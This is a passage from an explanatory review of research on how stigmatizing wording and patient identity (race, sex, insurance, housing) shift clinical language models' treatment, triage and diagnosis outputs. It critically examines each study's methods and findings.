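| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Knee pain with obesity | Continue the current plan | Order an MRI scan, or refer to a surgeon | Both |
| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit to drain excess fluid, or refer for a possible transplant | Both |
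| Suspected fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or complete workplace forms | Both |

On this scale, an average that falls by ten points could mean that one answer in five moved down a step.

All nine models leaned toward less care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single passage shifted the decisions by a statistically significant amount, and the scores kept falling as the number of passages rose. Passages expressing doubt lowered the treatment scores most, followed closely by blame and maligning. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that when no test can confirm an illness, a model has little evidence besides the patient's word. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 shifted most and GLM-5.0 least.

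The models also filled in a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes toward a patient, with questions about liking, respect and whether the patient is likely to exaggerate. Scores fell for every model and every condition, most sharply for sickle cell disease. Wording that blamed the patient lowered scores the most, and wording that expressed doubt lowered them the least. Part of the drop may not be bias. One question asks how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, and a note that calls him noncompliant gives some grounds for answering "likely".

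Stigmatizing wording had a much larger effect on treatment and attitudes than the patient's name, age, gender or race. The comparison is uneven, because a demographic change alters a few words, while the most stigmatizing notes had 21 reworded passages. Still, a hospital that tests a model only by swapping patients' race or sex could miss a larger problem.

#### How far the result reaches

The experiment is narrower than the number of queries suggests, because they all come from four base notes, each with 128 nearly identical variants. The statistical tests therefore show that the models respond reliably to the wording of these notes, but not how large the effect would be across a hospital's notes. Few real notes contain 21 such passages, so the result for a single passage is the most relevant one.

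The facts in the paired notes also differ a little. The neutral sickle cell note says that the man has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and sometimes needs more oxycodone than his prescription allows. The stigmatizing note says that he is "in our ED frequently" and "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". The neutral note connects his missed appointment to a move that left him far from the bus stop, whereas the stigmatizing note mentions the move and then says that he "no-showed". Some neutral notes are also sympathetic, and one calls a patient "understandably frustrated". Part of the measured effect may come from these differences in information and warmth. Real notes also combine these differences with judgmental wording, so a hospital would see the combined effect.

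None of the four questions has a single correct answer, and a lower score does not always mean worse care. For example, a doctor could reasonably keep a patient with knee pain on exercises for another month. The concern is that the recommendation changed even though the patient's condition was the same.

Two of the notes involve a possible diagnosis. The man with knee pain fears that he has torn a cartilage, and the MRI scan would show whether he is right. The man with widespread pain has no diagnosis yet, and offering him pregabalin implies that fibromyalgia is plausible. If a doctor followed a model that recommended less care, a cartilage tear could go undetected. Huang and colleagues did not ask the models to name a disease, so the link to missed or wrong diagnoses is an inference.

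#### Two attempts to remove the effect

In the main experiment, the team turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. To test whether more reasoning would help, it raised the setting to the maximum for the model with the largest shift in each condition. This reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, and scores still fell as stigmatizing passages accumulated. For Gemini on the cirrhosis note, the benefit almost disappeared in the versions with the most stigmatizing passages.

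In the other attempt, the model first rewrote the note in neutral language, using the researchers' definitions of doubt, blame and maligning, and then made its decision from the rewritten note. This helped less than longer reasoning, and neither method improved the attitude scores much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to recognize stigmatizing language even though it influences them. The instructions may also be partly responsible, because they required the model to keep every clinical fact and add nothing. It could turn "no-showed" into "missed his appointment" but could not state that the move had caused the absence, so even a flawless rewrite would have contained less information than the neutral note.

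### Emergency patients with known outcomes

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a triage study whose questions have a correct answer. Philip Jarrett and colleagues used the records of real emergency patients at Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC. They paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three LLMs with openly available weights had to predict which patient was more likely to get worse and should be seen first. With neutral clinical information, all three picked the right patient well above chance.

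The researchers then added a detail to the record, such as a psychiatric history, substance use or frequent visits to the emergency department, and checked whether the model's choice changed. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the team made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Labelling the patient a frequent visitor caused a harmful shift in every model and data set. In the worst case, it turned the choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in 9.4% of comparisons. The highest figure for a psychiatric history was 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

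At the highest rate, the frequent-visitor label would put the wrong patient first in about 94 of 1,000 such pairs. Average accuracy might not reflect this, because a label that lowers a patient's priority causes an error when the sicker patient has it and prevents one when the healthier patient does. These effects could cancel out across a hospital while patients with the label waited longer than others with the same illness.

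For each detail that the team phrased in two ways, the stigmatizing version reduced performance more than the neutral one, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. These differences are weaker evidence about wording than they appear, because the paired phrases also differ in content.

| Neutral version | Stigmatizing version |
|---|---|
| "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" | "17 visits in the past 12 months" |
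| "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" | "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" |

The first stigmatizing phrase is a count with no judgmental words, and it is more precise than its neutral counterpart. The second pair describes two different medical states, since a patient who injected heroin today has a higher risk of overdose and infection than one who is stable on treatment. Both examples test how a model uses a fact that carries stigma, and rewording the note would not remove that fact.

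The models compared two patients at a time and did not rank a full waiting room, and results varied considerably between models. Jarrett told Alexander that hospitals should therefore test each tool against real patient outcomes before using it. The study measured priority in the queue, and a patient who waits longer may still get the right diagnosis.

### Frequent visits and psychiatric history as evidence

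A doctor could object that a model should consider such details, because past visits and illnesses are part of a medical history. The objection is sound if patients with these details in their records get sicker, or less sick, than otherwise similar patients.

Suppose that 10% of the patients who arrive with chest pain later deteriorate, and that 20% of all chest pain patients are frequent visitors. If frequent visitors make up 28% of those who deteriorate, Bayes' rule gives the risk for a frequent visitor as

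(0.28 × 0.10) / 0.20 = 14%,

and the label should move the patient forward in the queue. If they make up only 12%, the risk is 6% and the label should move the patient back. The same true statement can justify either decision, depending on data that the note doesn't contain.

The data suggest that frequent visits more often point to higher risk. In the sample of MIMIC-IV patients that Choi and colleagues studied, those who died within a year had more visits on record than those who survived. People also return to hospital because they have several chronic illnesses. These differences appear over months, and risk over the next few hours could follow another pattern. But a model should move frequent visitors back in the queue only if there is evidence that they are safer to leave waiting, and they were not in the cases that Jarrett and colleagues counted.

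Psychiatric history is harder to judge. Some psychiatric drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, and a past overdose changes what a doctor should look for in a drowsy patient. But clinicians sometimes attribute physical symptoms to a psychiatric diagnosis and delay the physical examination. *Although I'm mentally ill* (2026), a study of people with experience of mental illness, calls this diagnostic overshadowing. Participants said this happened after they disclosed their diagnosis, and they felt the diagnosis also made institutions less willing to believe them.

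A model can learn doctors' bias from diagnosis codes, because patients who aren't tested may have a disease that is never coded. If doctors dismissed chest pain in patients with a psychiatric history, that history would look like evidence of a healthy heart. Deterioration is a safer measure than a diagnosis code because staff usually notice and record a collapse even if nobody suspected the disease.

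#### Does deleting the words help?

Judgmental words might carry medical information, so deleting them could make predictions worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Echoes of Biases*, using a language model that predicted whether patients would die in hospital from their intensive care notes in MIMIC-III. They searched the notes for 33 terms, including "noncompliant", "refused", "abuser" and "combative".

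Removing the judgmental terms from the training notes improved predictions of death. With notes from the first 24 hours in intensive care, the gap between Black and White patients in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, shrank from 2.97 to 0.05 percentage points. The terms also worsened the predictions of a model that had already trained on the full text. They seem to add more noise than signal when a model predicts death.

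This is a strict test because several of the terms have medical uses. In intensive care, "compliance" often describes how easily a patient's lungs expand on a ventilator, and a patient may be "combative" because of delirium or lack of oxygen. The list also contains "compliant" and "adherent", which praise the patient, and "narcotics", which can simply name a type of drug. Deleting such words should remove useful information, yet the model improved. However, the study covers only one kind of model, one hospital and one outcome, and a word that does not help predict death could still help predict a diagnosis. For example, "substance abuse" is an obvious clue to a substance use diagnosis code.

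Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians who shared patients with many colleagues were more likely to have written one of the terms, and that removing only these clinicians' terms worked better than removing everyone's. The number of patients each clinician treated may explain the first finding. Liu and colleagues recorded only whether a clinician had used the terms, and someone who treats more patients tends to share patients with more colleagues and has more chances to write a listed word.

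### Misreading without stigma

A model can reach an unfair conclusion from a respectful phrase. For example, the CORe model occasionally interpreted "abstinent from alcohol" as alcohol dependence. The error concerns negation, since "abstinent" denies drinking without a word such as "no" or "not". Van Aken and colleagues found that negation did not generally mislead the model.

Even this example is not clear-cut. Clinicians seldom describe someone as abstinent unless drinking was once a problem, so the phrase suggests past dependence. ICD-9 files alcohol dependence in remission under the same three-digit code, 303, as current dependence. If the patient is in recovery, a prediction of alcohol dependence could therefore match the coder's answer, although a doctor who saw only "alcohol dependence" on a screen would wrongly think it was current. The prediction is false for a patient who has never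 drunk.

Researchers can test whether stigmatizing wording changes a model's output by comparing two phrases with the same meaning but different tone. To test for misreading, they compare phrases with opposite meanings, such as "drinks heavily" and "abstinent from alcohol", and check that the output changes. The two problems also need different fixes, since replacing "abuser" with "person with a substance use disorder" would not help a model that misses a negation.

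Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested opposite phrases in triage. Zhang asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the urgency of 220 emergency visits from a public sample of MIMIC-IV, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Zhang then added one sentence about something that should not affect urgency by itself. The 32 subjects included insurance, missed appointments, neighborhood crime and earlier emergency visits, and each had a favorable and an unfavorable version. For earlier visits, the patient had either made none in the past year or come several times in six months.

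For about three-quarters of the subjects, the favorable and unfavorable versions produced significantly different urgency levels. For some others, both versions moved the level in the same direction, as if mentioning the subject mattered more than what the sentence said about it. Zhang takes this as a sign that the model reacts to particular words without understanding them. That may be so, but the study compared these notes with notes that had no added sentence. A control sentence on an irrelevant subject, such as the color of the patient's coat, would have shown whether any extra sentence has the same effect.

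Some of the sentences still contain medical information, despite Zhang's efforts to remove it. One says that the patient left hospital within the past two weeks, and another that the patient reports frequent fatigue. A nurse might well raise the urgency for either. The safest conclusion is that background details easily change a small 2024 model's decisions, and that some of those details should have a small effect.

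Zhang describes unfavorable versions making the model assign greater urgency, whereas the frequent-visitor label in the larger study lowered a patient's priority. The studies used different models and tasks, and background details evidently do not shift every model's decisions in the same direction. Even a shift toward more care can be unfair. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, and White patients in the data were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive by ambulance, so White patients would tend to be rated more urgent for the same illness.

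### Stigmatizing text that models write

LLMs also produce stigmatizing language, which can enter a summary or draft note and reach the next reader. Yang, Gu and colleagues looked for it in the reasoning that models write before answering, and Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) summarizes their results. The team ran 107 LLMs on each of 35 tasks with real clinical data and searched the reasoning with software that psychiatrists had validated.

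Stigmatizing terms appeared at least once in 84.06% of the combinations, but the average rates were low, at 1.97% for open models and 1.60% for proprietary ones. The highest rate for a single combination was 33.33%. Models built for step-by-step reasoning had a higher rate than others (2.35% against 1.70%), possibly because longer text gives more chances for a term to appear. Medical models did not do significantly better than general ones.

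In 19.76% of the combinations, the model's text was more stigmatizing than the patient notes it was given, so models sometimes add stigma that no clinician wrote.

In the study, models with higher stigma rates tended to score lower on the tasks, which Yesil Science presents as proof that stigma hurts accuracy. The correlation was −0.304, so differences in stigma account for about 9% of the differences in accuracy. Weaker models could both use more stigmatizing language and answer less accurately without one causing the other. Instructions in the prompt cut stigma rates by up to 91.91% without reducing accuracy. If the stigmatizing terms had been causing wrong answers, removing most of them should have raised accuracy.

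The success of those instructions is consistent with the failure of self-rewriting in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. A prompt can stop a model from writing "drug-seeking" in its own text, but if a clinician's note contains the phrase, it may still affect the treatment the model recommends.

### An experiment that measured diagnosis

Wislocki, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, asked for diagnoses but varied the patient's history rather than the tone of the note. Their cases described an adult with clear symptoms of either obsessive-compulsive disorder or a substance use disorder. In some versions, the person had also experienced a serious car accident or a sexual assault after the symptoms began. Nothing in the cases supported a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

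Four LLMs rated the likelihood of each diagnosis from 1 to 7, and the team repeated every version 20 times. The table shows the average rating for PTSD in the obsessive-compulsive case, where the correct rating was close to 1.

| Model | No trauma | Car accident | Sexual assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 3.33 | 5.13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.00 | 3.93 | 5.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.00 | 5.15 | 6.00 |
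| Llama 3 | 1.01 | 4.28 | 5.80 |

Some increase is reasonable, because PTSD requires a trauma. But Wislocki and colleagues point out that around 90% of people go through a traumatic event at some point and far fewer develop a related disorder, so a jump from 1 to 6 with no symptoms is much too large.

The models nevertheless kept the correct diagnosis near the top of the scale. When they had to name one diagnosis, GPT-4o mini, Claude and Gemini were right every time. Llama chose PTSD in 37.5% of its answers to the obsessive-compulsive case, and did so only in versions that included a sexual assault. A stigmatized history can add a wrong diagnosis to a model's list without displacing the correct one, which matters for tools that show doctors a ranked list or a set of probabilities.

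The team gave the same cases to 232 mental health professionals, and the models were generally less biased than the professionals. The models also chose the right diagnosis more often for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and for substance use disorder when the case included a sexual assault. The cases were short and psychiatric, and the models date from 2024. A similar test in hospital medicine could give a model neutral and stigmatizing versions of the same admission note and compare the diseases it lists.

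## Do models treat patients differently by race, sex or other identity?

In their experiments on judgmental wording, Huang et al. and Jarrett et al. both found that the patient's race and sex had small or inconsistent effects. Studies designed to measure the effect of identity have produced conflicting results. Some report differences in the same direction across every model tested, while one of the largest found almost none.

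Researchers can run a model on real patients and compare its errors between groups. This comparison reflects everything that differs between the groups, including gaps in their notes and errors in their labels. They can also run a counterfactual test, which isolates the model's response to identity but would not detect that a model misses more disease in poor patients because clinicians recorded less about them.

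### Filling in the patient's sex

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, took SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific articles, and trained it further on the clinical notes in MIMIC-III. They then gave it sentences with the patient's sex blanked out, such as one about a 45-year-old with a history of diabetes, and recorded the probability it gave to male and female words in the gap. Their score adjusts for how readily the model predicts each word anyway.

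Before training on hospital notes, the model scored male and female words significantly differently for two of eight topics. After training, it did so for seven, including diabetes, HIV and high blood pressure, and it scored the male words higher each time. The notes account for part of this shift. Men make up 55.8% of the MIMIC-III patients whose discharge notes mention high blood pressure, although the condition is about equally common in men and women generally. But women make up 51.6% of the patients whose notes mention mental illness, and the model still scored male words higher for that topic.

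In another of the paper's tests, the model completed "sent to" with "hospital" when the sentence described a White patient as belligerent and violent, and with "prison" when the patient was Black. The model was the original SciBERT, so the association did not come from hospital notes. The example is a single sentence, chosen as an illustration.

### Whom the model misses

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their model made worse predictions for some groups, which word associations alone cannot show. They compared its recall between groups on 57 prediction tasks. One task was predicting death in hospital. The other 56 came from 28 diagnosis targets, made up of 25 groups of diagnosis codes and three broader categories, such as any chronic disease. The model predicted each target once from the first note and once from a larger set of notes that included discharge summaries. For race and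 insurance, the researchers compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most.

| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap | Tasks in which this group had the higher recall |
|---|---|---|
| Men (compared with women) | 13 | 8 |
| English speakers (compared with others) | 7 | 2 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 5 |
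| Medicare patients | 33 | 28 |
| Privately insured patients | 15 | 1 |
| Medicaid patients | 20 | 4 |

Across 57 tasks, chance alone would produce about three statistically significant gaps between two groups at the usual threshold, and more where the researchers picked the largest of several gaps. The counts for White and Black patients are therefore weak evidence on their own, but many of the gaps by ethnicity and insurance remained after a correction for multiple tests. Recall was mostly higher for non-English speakers than for English speakers, even though the non-English speakers had less detailed notes.

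Insurance had the largest effect, and much of it probably reflects age. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, who have more disease. The model flagged Medicare patients more often, so it caught more of the sick ones but also raised more false alarms among the healthy ones. A single alert threshold tends to do this whenever one group has more disease than another. Hispanic patients had the reverse pattern. Their recall was lower in all seven tasks where recall differed, and they had fewer false alarms in all 20 tasks where false alarms differed. They may have been healthier, or clinicians and coders may have recorded less of their disease. The study treated the hospital's diagnosis codes as correct, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

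The team also tried to remove gender information from the model by adding an adversary, a second network that tries to guess the patient's gender from the numbers the model produces. Training penalized the model whenever the adversary succeeded. The number of tasks with a recall gap between men and women fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a gap in false alarms stayed at 20. A classifier trained afterwards could still recover information about patients' identities, so the model had learned to defeat that particular adversary without losing the information.

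### The same note with a different patient

Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, ran counterfactual tests on the standard diagnosis task. They changed only the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in each of the 9,829 test notes, then compared a model's average predictions across the versions. They did not score the predictions against the diagnosis codes, because the codes may contain the same biases as the model.

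The three tested models share an architecture and were trained on the same hospital codes. They differ only in the medical text used for their earlier training. Their AUROCs for diagnosis were almost equal, at 83.75% for PubMedBERT, 83.54% for CORe and 82.81% for BioBERT, but their predictions responded quite differently to patient identity. PubMedBERT, which a hospital would have picked if it chose among these models by AUROC, was the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity.

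When a note described the patient as transgender, PubMedBERT lowered the probability of most common diagnoses, with heart rhythm disorders and drug abuse among the few exceptions. All three models also predicted a lower risk of death. CORe's average predicted risk was 22.9% for transgender patients, 23.9% for women and 24.5% for men. The training data contained only seven transgender cases, far too few for a model to learn how disease differs in transgender patients. Most of these patients were fairly young, which probably explains the lower predicted risk. An older transgender patient with heart failure would then get a lower estimate because the transgender patients in the training data were mostly young.

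Mentioning any ethnicity lowered the predicted risk of death in all three models. In CORe, the risk was 24.3% with no mention and ranged from 23.5% for White patients to 23.9% for African American patients when ethnicity was mentioned. Clinicians write down ethnicity only occasionally, so the mention itself may have become a signal.

The effects on diagnosis were less consistent. CORe and BioBERT lowered the predicted probability of many diagnoses for African American patients. PubMedBERT raised the predicted probability of high blood pressure and drug abuse for them, and of unspecified anemia for Hispanic patients.

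These changes in the averages are small. The gender differences in the models' predictions were about a tenth the size of those in the training data, so the models used gender as one clue among many. As in the smaller test of CORe on 20 notes, predicted risk also peaked at certain ages without a medical reason. For example, the models gave 73-year-olds a higher risk of heart rhythm disorders than 74-year-olds, evidently because they treat the two ages as unrelated words.

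### Inferring race when the note does not state it

The invented example of groups A and B, in which a model learned one hospital's uneven coding, works only if notes reveal a patient's group. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this for race, using nursing notes on 28,032 Black and White patients from MIMIC-III and 29,807 from Columbia University Medical Center. They deleted words such as "Black", "African-American", "Caucasian" and "White", and at Columbia they also deleted place names that could reveal race. Models trained on the remaining text distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.83 on the MIMIC-III notes and 0.78 on the Columbia notes.

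Some of the clues were medical, such as "sickle" and "asthma" for Black patients, who more often have those conditions. Others reflected what nurses noticed or chose to write. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, although these signs matter on any skin, and a nurse who misses them on dark skin leaves them out of the note. Among married women in Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. At Columbia, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. Removing the 25 most revealing words for each race lowered the Boston AUROC only to 0.73.

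Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from redacted notes. They were right 54% of the time and said in about three-quarters of cases that they were guessing. The researchers conclude that human reviewers could not tell if a model was relying on race. Comparing the physicians' accuracy with the model's would be unfair, because the researchers had picked four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two about which it was unsure, so the model would also have scored about 50% on these ten. The physicians' frequent guessing still suggests that the clues are too faint for a person to notice in a single reading.

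A model's ability to recognize race does no harm unless something in the training data depends on race. To test this, the team took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, randomly assigned half of them an imaginary condition, and simulated a treatment that doctors gave less often to Black patients. They trained a simple model on the condition and the patients' notes, with words for race removed. When doctors treated Black patients 10 percentage points less often, the model recommended the treatment to them 3 points less often. When the difference in treatment was 30 points, the gap in the model's recommendations was almost 10 points. In both cases, the model reproduced about a third of the bias.

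The same mechanism should apply to diagnosis codes, because a model cannot distinguish a treatment that doctors withheld from a disease that nobody recorded. The size of the effect will differ, because nursing notes written throughout a stay contain more clues about the patient's family and background than an admission note does.

### Does the bias come from the notes?

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, argues that more balanced training notes would not be enough to correct a model's demographic associations, because the model does more than repeat associations from its training text. ClinicalBERT is a widely used model trained on MIMIC-III notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black male" and measured how each description changed the probability of words such as "agitated",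 "refused" and "requested", with White men as the reference. Soetan then compared the direction of each change with how often the word appears in real notes on that group.

Soetan reports 32 statistically significant associations, of which 21 (65.6%) went in the opposite direction from those in the notes. For example, "requested" appears 8.46 times per 10,000 words in notes on Black patients and 4.49 times in notes on White patients, but the model considered the word less likely after "Black" than after "White". Soetan concludes that the model creates most of its bias rather than inheriting it.

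The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The paper's tables list 17 significant associations, not 32, so a reader cannot check the 65.6% figure. The comparison text also appears to be very small. Every rate published for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which suggests a sample of only about 2,100 words, so a rate of zero for "agitated" means little. ClinicalBERT had already learned from biomedical articles and general text before it was trained on hospital notes, so an association that contradicts the notes may come from those sources. The model was also tested on words next to the word "Black", and a word that is common in Black patients' notes need not be common there. The audit measured word probabilities and did not test diagnoses.

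### Early tests of general language models

In the best-known early test of a general LLM, Zack and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-4 on teaching cases, diagnostic reasoning, treatment plans and judgments about patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that GPT-4 failed to reflect how diseases are distributed across the population and wrote stereotyped patient cases. Models have changed so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest.

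*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports tests of three Chinese models on similar tasks. Their biases varied with the model, the task and the patient's characteristics. Qwen, for instance, suggested transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's. Education made less difference than sex, ethnicity, income or insurance.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a much larger test, which Omar and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2025. They gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social and demographic description, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the case described the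 patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The review reports a roughly six- to sevenfold excess of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients. The models also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for others. No clinical guideline supported these differences.

A bias in this study could therefore lead to too much or too little care. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and suggesting a psychiatric assessment could encourage diagnostic overshadowing.

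### Swapping men and women in emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026) also audited whether gender affects LLM triage, in *EQUITRIAGE*. They built 9,346 pairs of short emergency cases from MIMIC records, keeping the real complaint, vital signs and medicines and adding invented names. The two cases in a pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five LLMs assigned each case one of the five triage levels.

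The share of pairs in which the level changed ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. Some of these changes may not be caused by the patient's gender, because models can give different answers to the same text. In another condition, the researchers removed the name, gender and age from every case, which should have made the two texts in each pair identical. The table compares the conditions. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, is the number of pairs per 100 in which the woman got the less urgent level, minus the number in which the man did.

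| Model | Pairs that changed after the gender swap | Pairs that changed with identity removed | Net disadvantage to women, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 |

Most of the changes in DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron therefore look like noise. But random changes should favor men and women equally often, and DeepSeek put the woman at the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. This imbalance disappeared when the cases no longer mentioned gender. Gemini had a smaller imbalance in the same direction. For GPT and Mistral, the difference could be due to chance.

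Chest pain had the largest imbalance. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Women with heart attacks already tend to wait longer and get fewer tests than men, so a model with this tilt would add to that disparity. The same paper describes a study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, France, in which an LLM gave a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the record described the patient as a woman. If that figure is in percentage points, it is close to Gemini's tilt.

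The cues that led to bias also differed between models. DeepSeek's ratings disadvantaged women when only the word for gender changed, but not when only the name changed. Gemini's ratings did so only when both changed.

### Adding a race to the case

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested the effect of race in 120 emergency cases from MIMIC, using versions of each case that differed only in the race label. They ran five copies of each of five openly available models, first with each copy answering alone and then with the copies reading one another's answers before settling on one. They tried four arrangements of which copies could read which others' answers.

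When one copy of a model answered alone, changing the patient's race from Black to White altered the urgency level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. Where the level changed, the Black patient was usually rated more urgent, by 63 to 26 for the most balanced model and 99 to 11 for the least balanced. After discussion, teams still rated the Black patient as more urgent on average in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. The average difference was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level, equivalent to roughly two to seven patients in 100 moving up one level.

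The team's accuracy was almost identical for the two versions. When Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain their decisions, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race. A doctor who read one patient's result and explanation would see nothing wrong, because the bias becomes visible only when someone runs both versions of the same patient's case through the system.

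In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 352 real emergency visits by children. They presented the cases first without any social information and then with one added phrase about race, language, insurance, housing or a similar subject. They instructed the models to ignore such details.

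The base version of Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 19.0% of cases after the phrase for Black children was added and in 15.9% after the phrase for White children. For both groups, the changes went toward less urgency slightly more often than toward more. The model seems to react mostly to having an extra line about race, more than to which race it names. Random variation did not cause the changes, since the model gave identical answers in five repeated runs.

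Other phrases shifted the urgency mostly in one direction. Adding that the family needed an interpreter raised it in 17.1% of cases and lowered it in 8.8%, while adding that they spoke English raised it in 4.8% and lowered it in 14.2%. Mentioning stable housing lowered it in 18.2% of cases and almost never raised it, while mentioning homelessness mostly raised it. The model apparently treated signs of a secure life as evidence that the child was less sick.

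Large size and medical training did not stop models from changing their answers when the researchers added a demographic phrase. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in more than half of the cases, and the medical model MedGemma-27B in about 40%. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that the team trained on triage cases did so in under 5%. Lee and colleagues, who compared LLMs with older triage methods, also found differences between combinations of sex and race.

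### A large study that found almost nothing

The pain study by Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations. It used 50 cases from Q-Pain, a collection that clinicians wrote for bias testing, and six of the researchers' own. Each case appeared in versions covering four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others only suggested them through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose.

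None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. Six comparisons were significant within a single model, and all six favored Black patients. Switching the patient's identity changed an answer only about half a percentage point more often than asking the same question again.

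In the Q-Pain cases, the choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. The White man got the high opioid dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's. Two patients with the same pain could receive very different advice because their hospitals use different models, and comparing races within one model would not detect this.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. Some report the share of answers that changed when the patient's identity was swapped, which makes most models look biased because it includes random changes. Others report averages, which can miss a bias that affects a few patients in 100. In the gender audit, men and women to whom DeepSeek gave the same urgency level were admitted to hospital at nearly equal rates, differing by at most 1.3 percentage points. Its ratings were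 therefore well calibrated by gender, even though it gave the same case a lower urgency rating when the patient was a woman.

Sample size also explains part of the difference in results. With 9,346 pairs, the gender audit could detect a tilt of two to four patients in 100. The pain study used only 50 Q-Pain cases. Its estimates of pain ratings were precise, but it could only rule out differences of more than about 16 percentage points in how often an opioid was offered. It could therefore have missed a tilt in prescribing as large as DeepSeek's in triage, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

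#### Stated and inferred identity

Developers train recent models to be careful about race and sex, so an explicit label may prompt a guarded answer that a name would not. The pain study tested for this and found no bias with names either. The cue does matter in other settings. Young and Matthews cite an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed a model's answers in ways that only partly overlapped. A test that uses only the word "Black" may therefore not predict how a model treats a patient whose race it infers from other details.

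#### Real and synthetic notes

Written cases are short, so the patient's identity makes up a larger share of the model's information than in a long admission note. In a trial run of the pain study, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time, regardless of the patient's race. Identity may likewise have little influence when a long note contains many findings.

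If researchers change "White" to "Black" in a real note, the other clues to race that Adam and colleagues found still match a White patient, which probably weakens the measured effect. Studies of real cases have reached different conclusions. In one that the pain paper describes, GPT-4 and Gemini rated pain alike for all races and sexes in 40 real MIMIC cases. In another, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer stays for White patients.

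#### Older and newer models

The Q-Pain cases have been used to test both older and newer models. Q-Pain found that the treatment GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended differed significantly between groups defined by race and gender. The 2026 study found no reliable differences in its models on the same 50 cases. The cases have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training, but that would not by itself make a model treat all races alike. Newer models are probably less biased on explicit questions like these, but they are not free of bias in general, since the models that showed gender bias in triage were also recent. Most audits use small or cheap models, and their results may not hold for the strongest ones.

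#### Urgency, treatment and diagnosis

Few LLM audits test diagnosis. The closest evidence in the pain paper's review is FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 paired medical exam questions in which only the patient's identity changes. Twelve LLMs had accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between groups. Exam questions do not resemble admission notes, but a wrong answer is at least an error of medical judgment, not only a difference in priority. Question format also had an effect in a study of hiring, lending and medical triage, where asking a model to rank people instead of rating them shifted the results about as much as changing their names.

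### Which differences make medical sense

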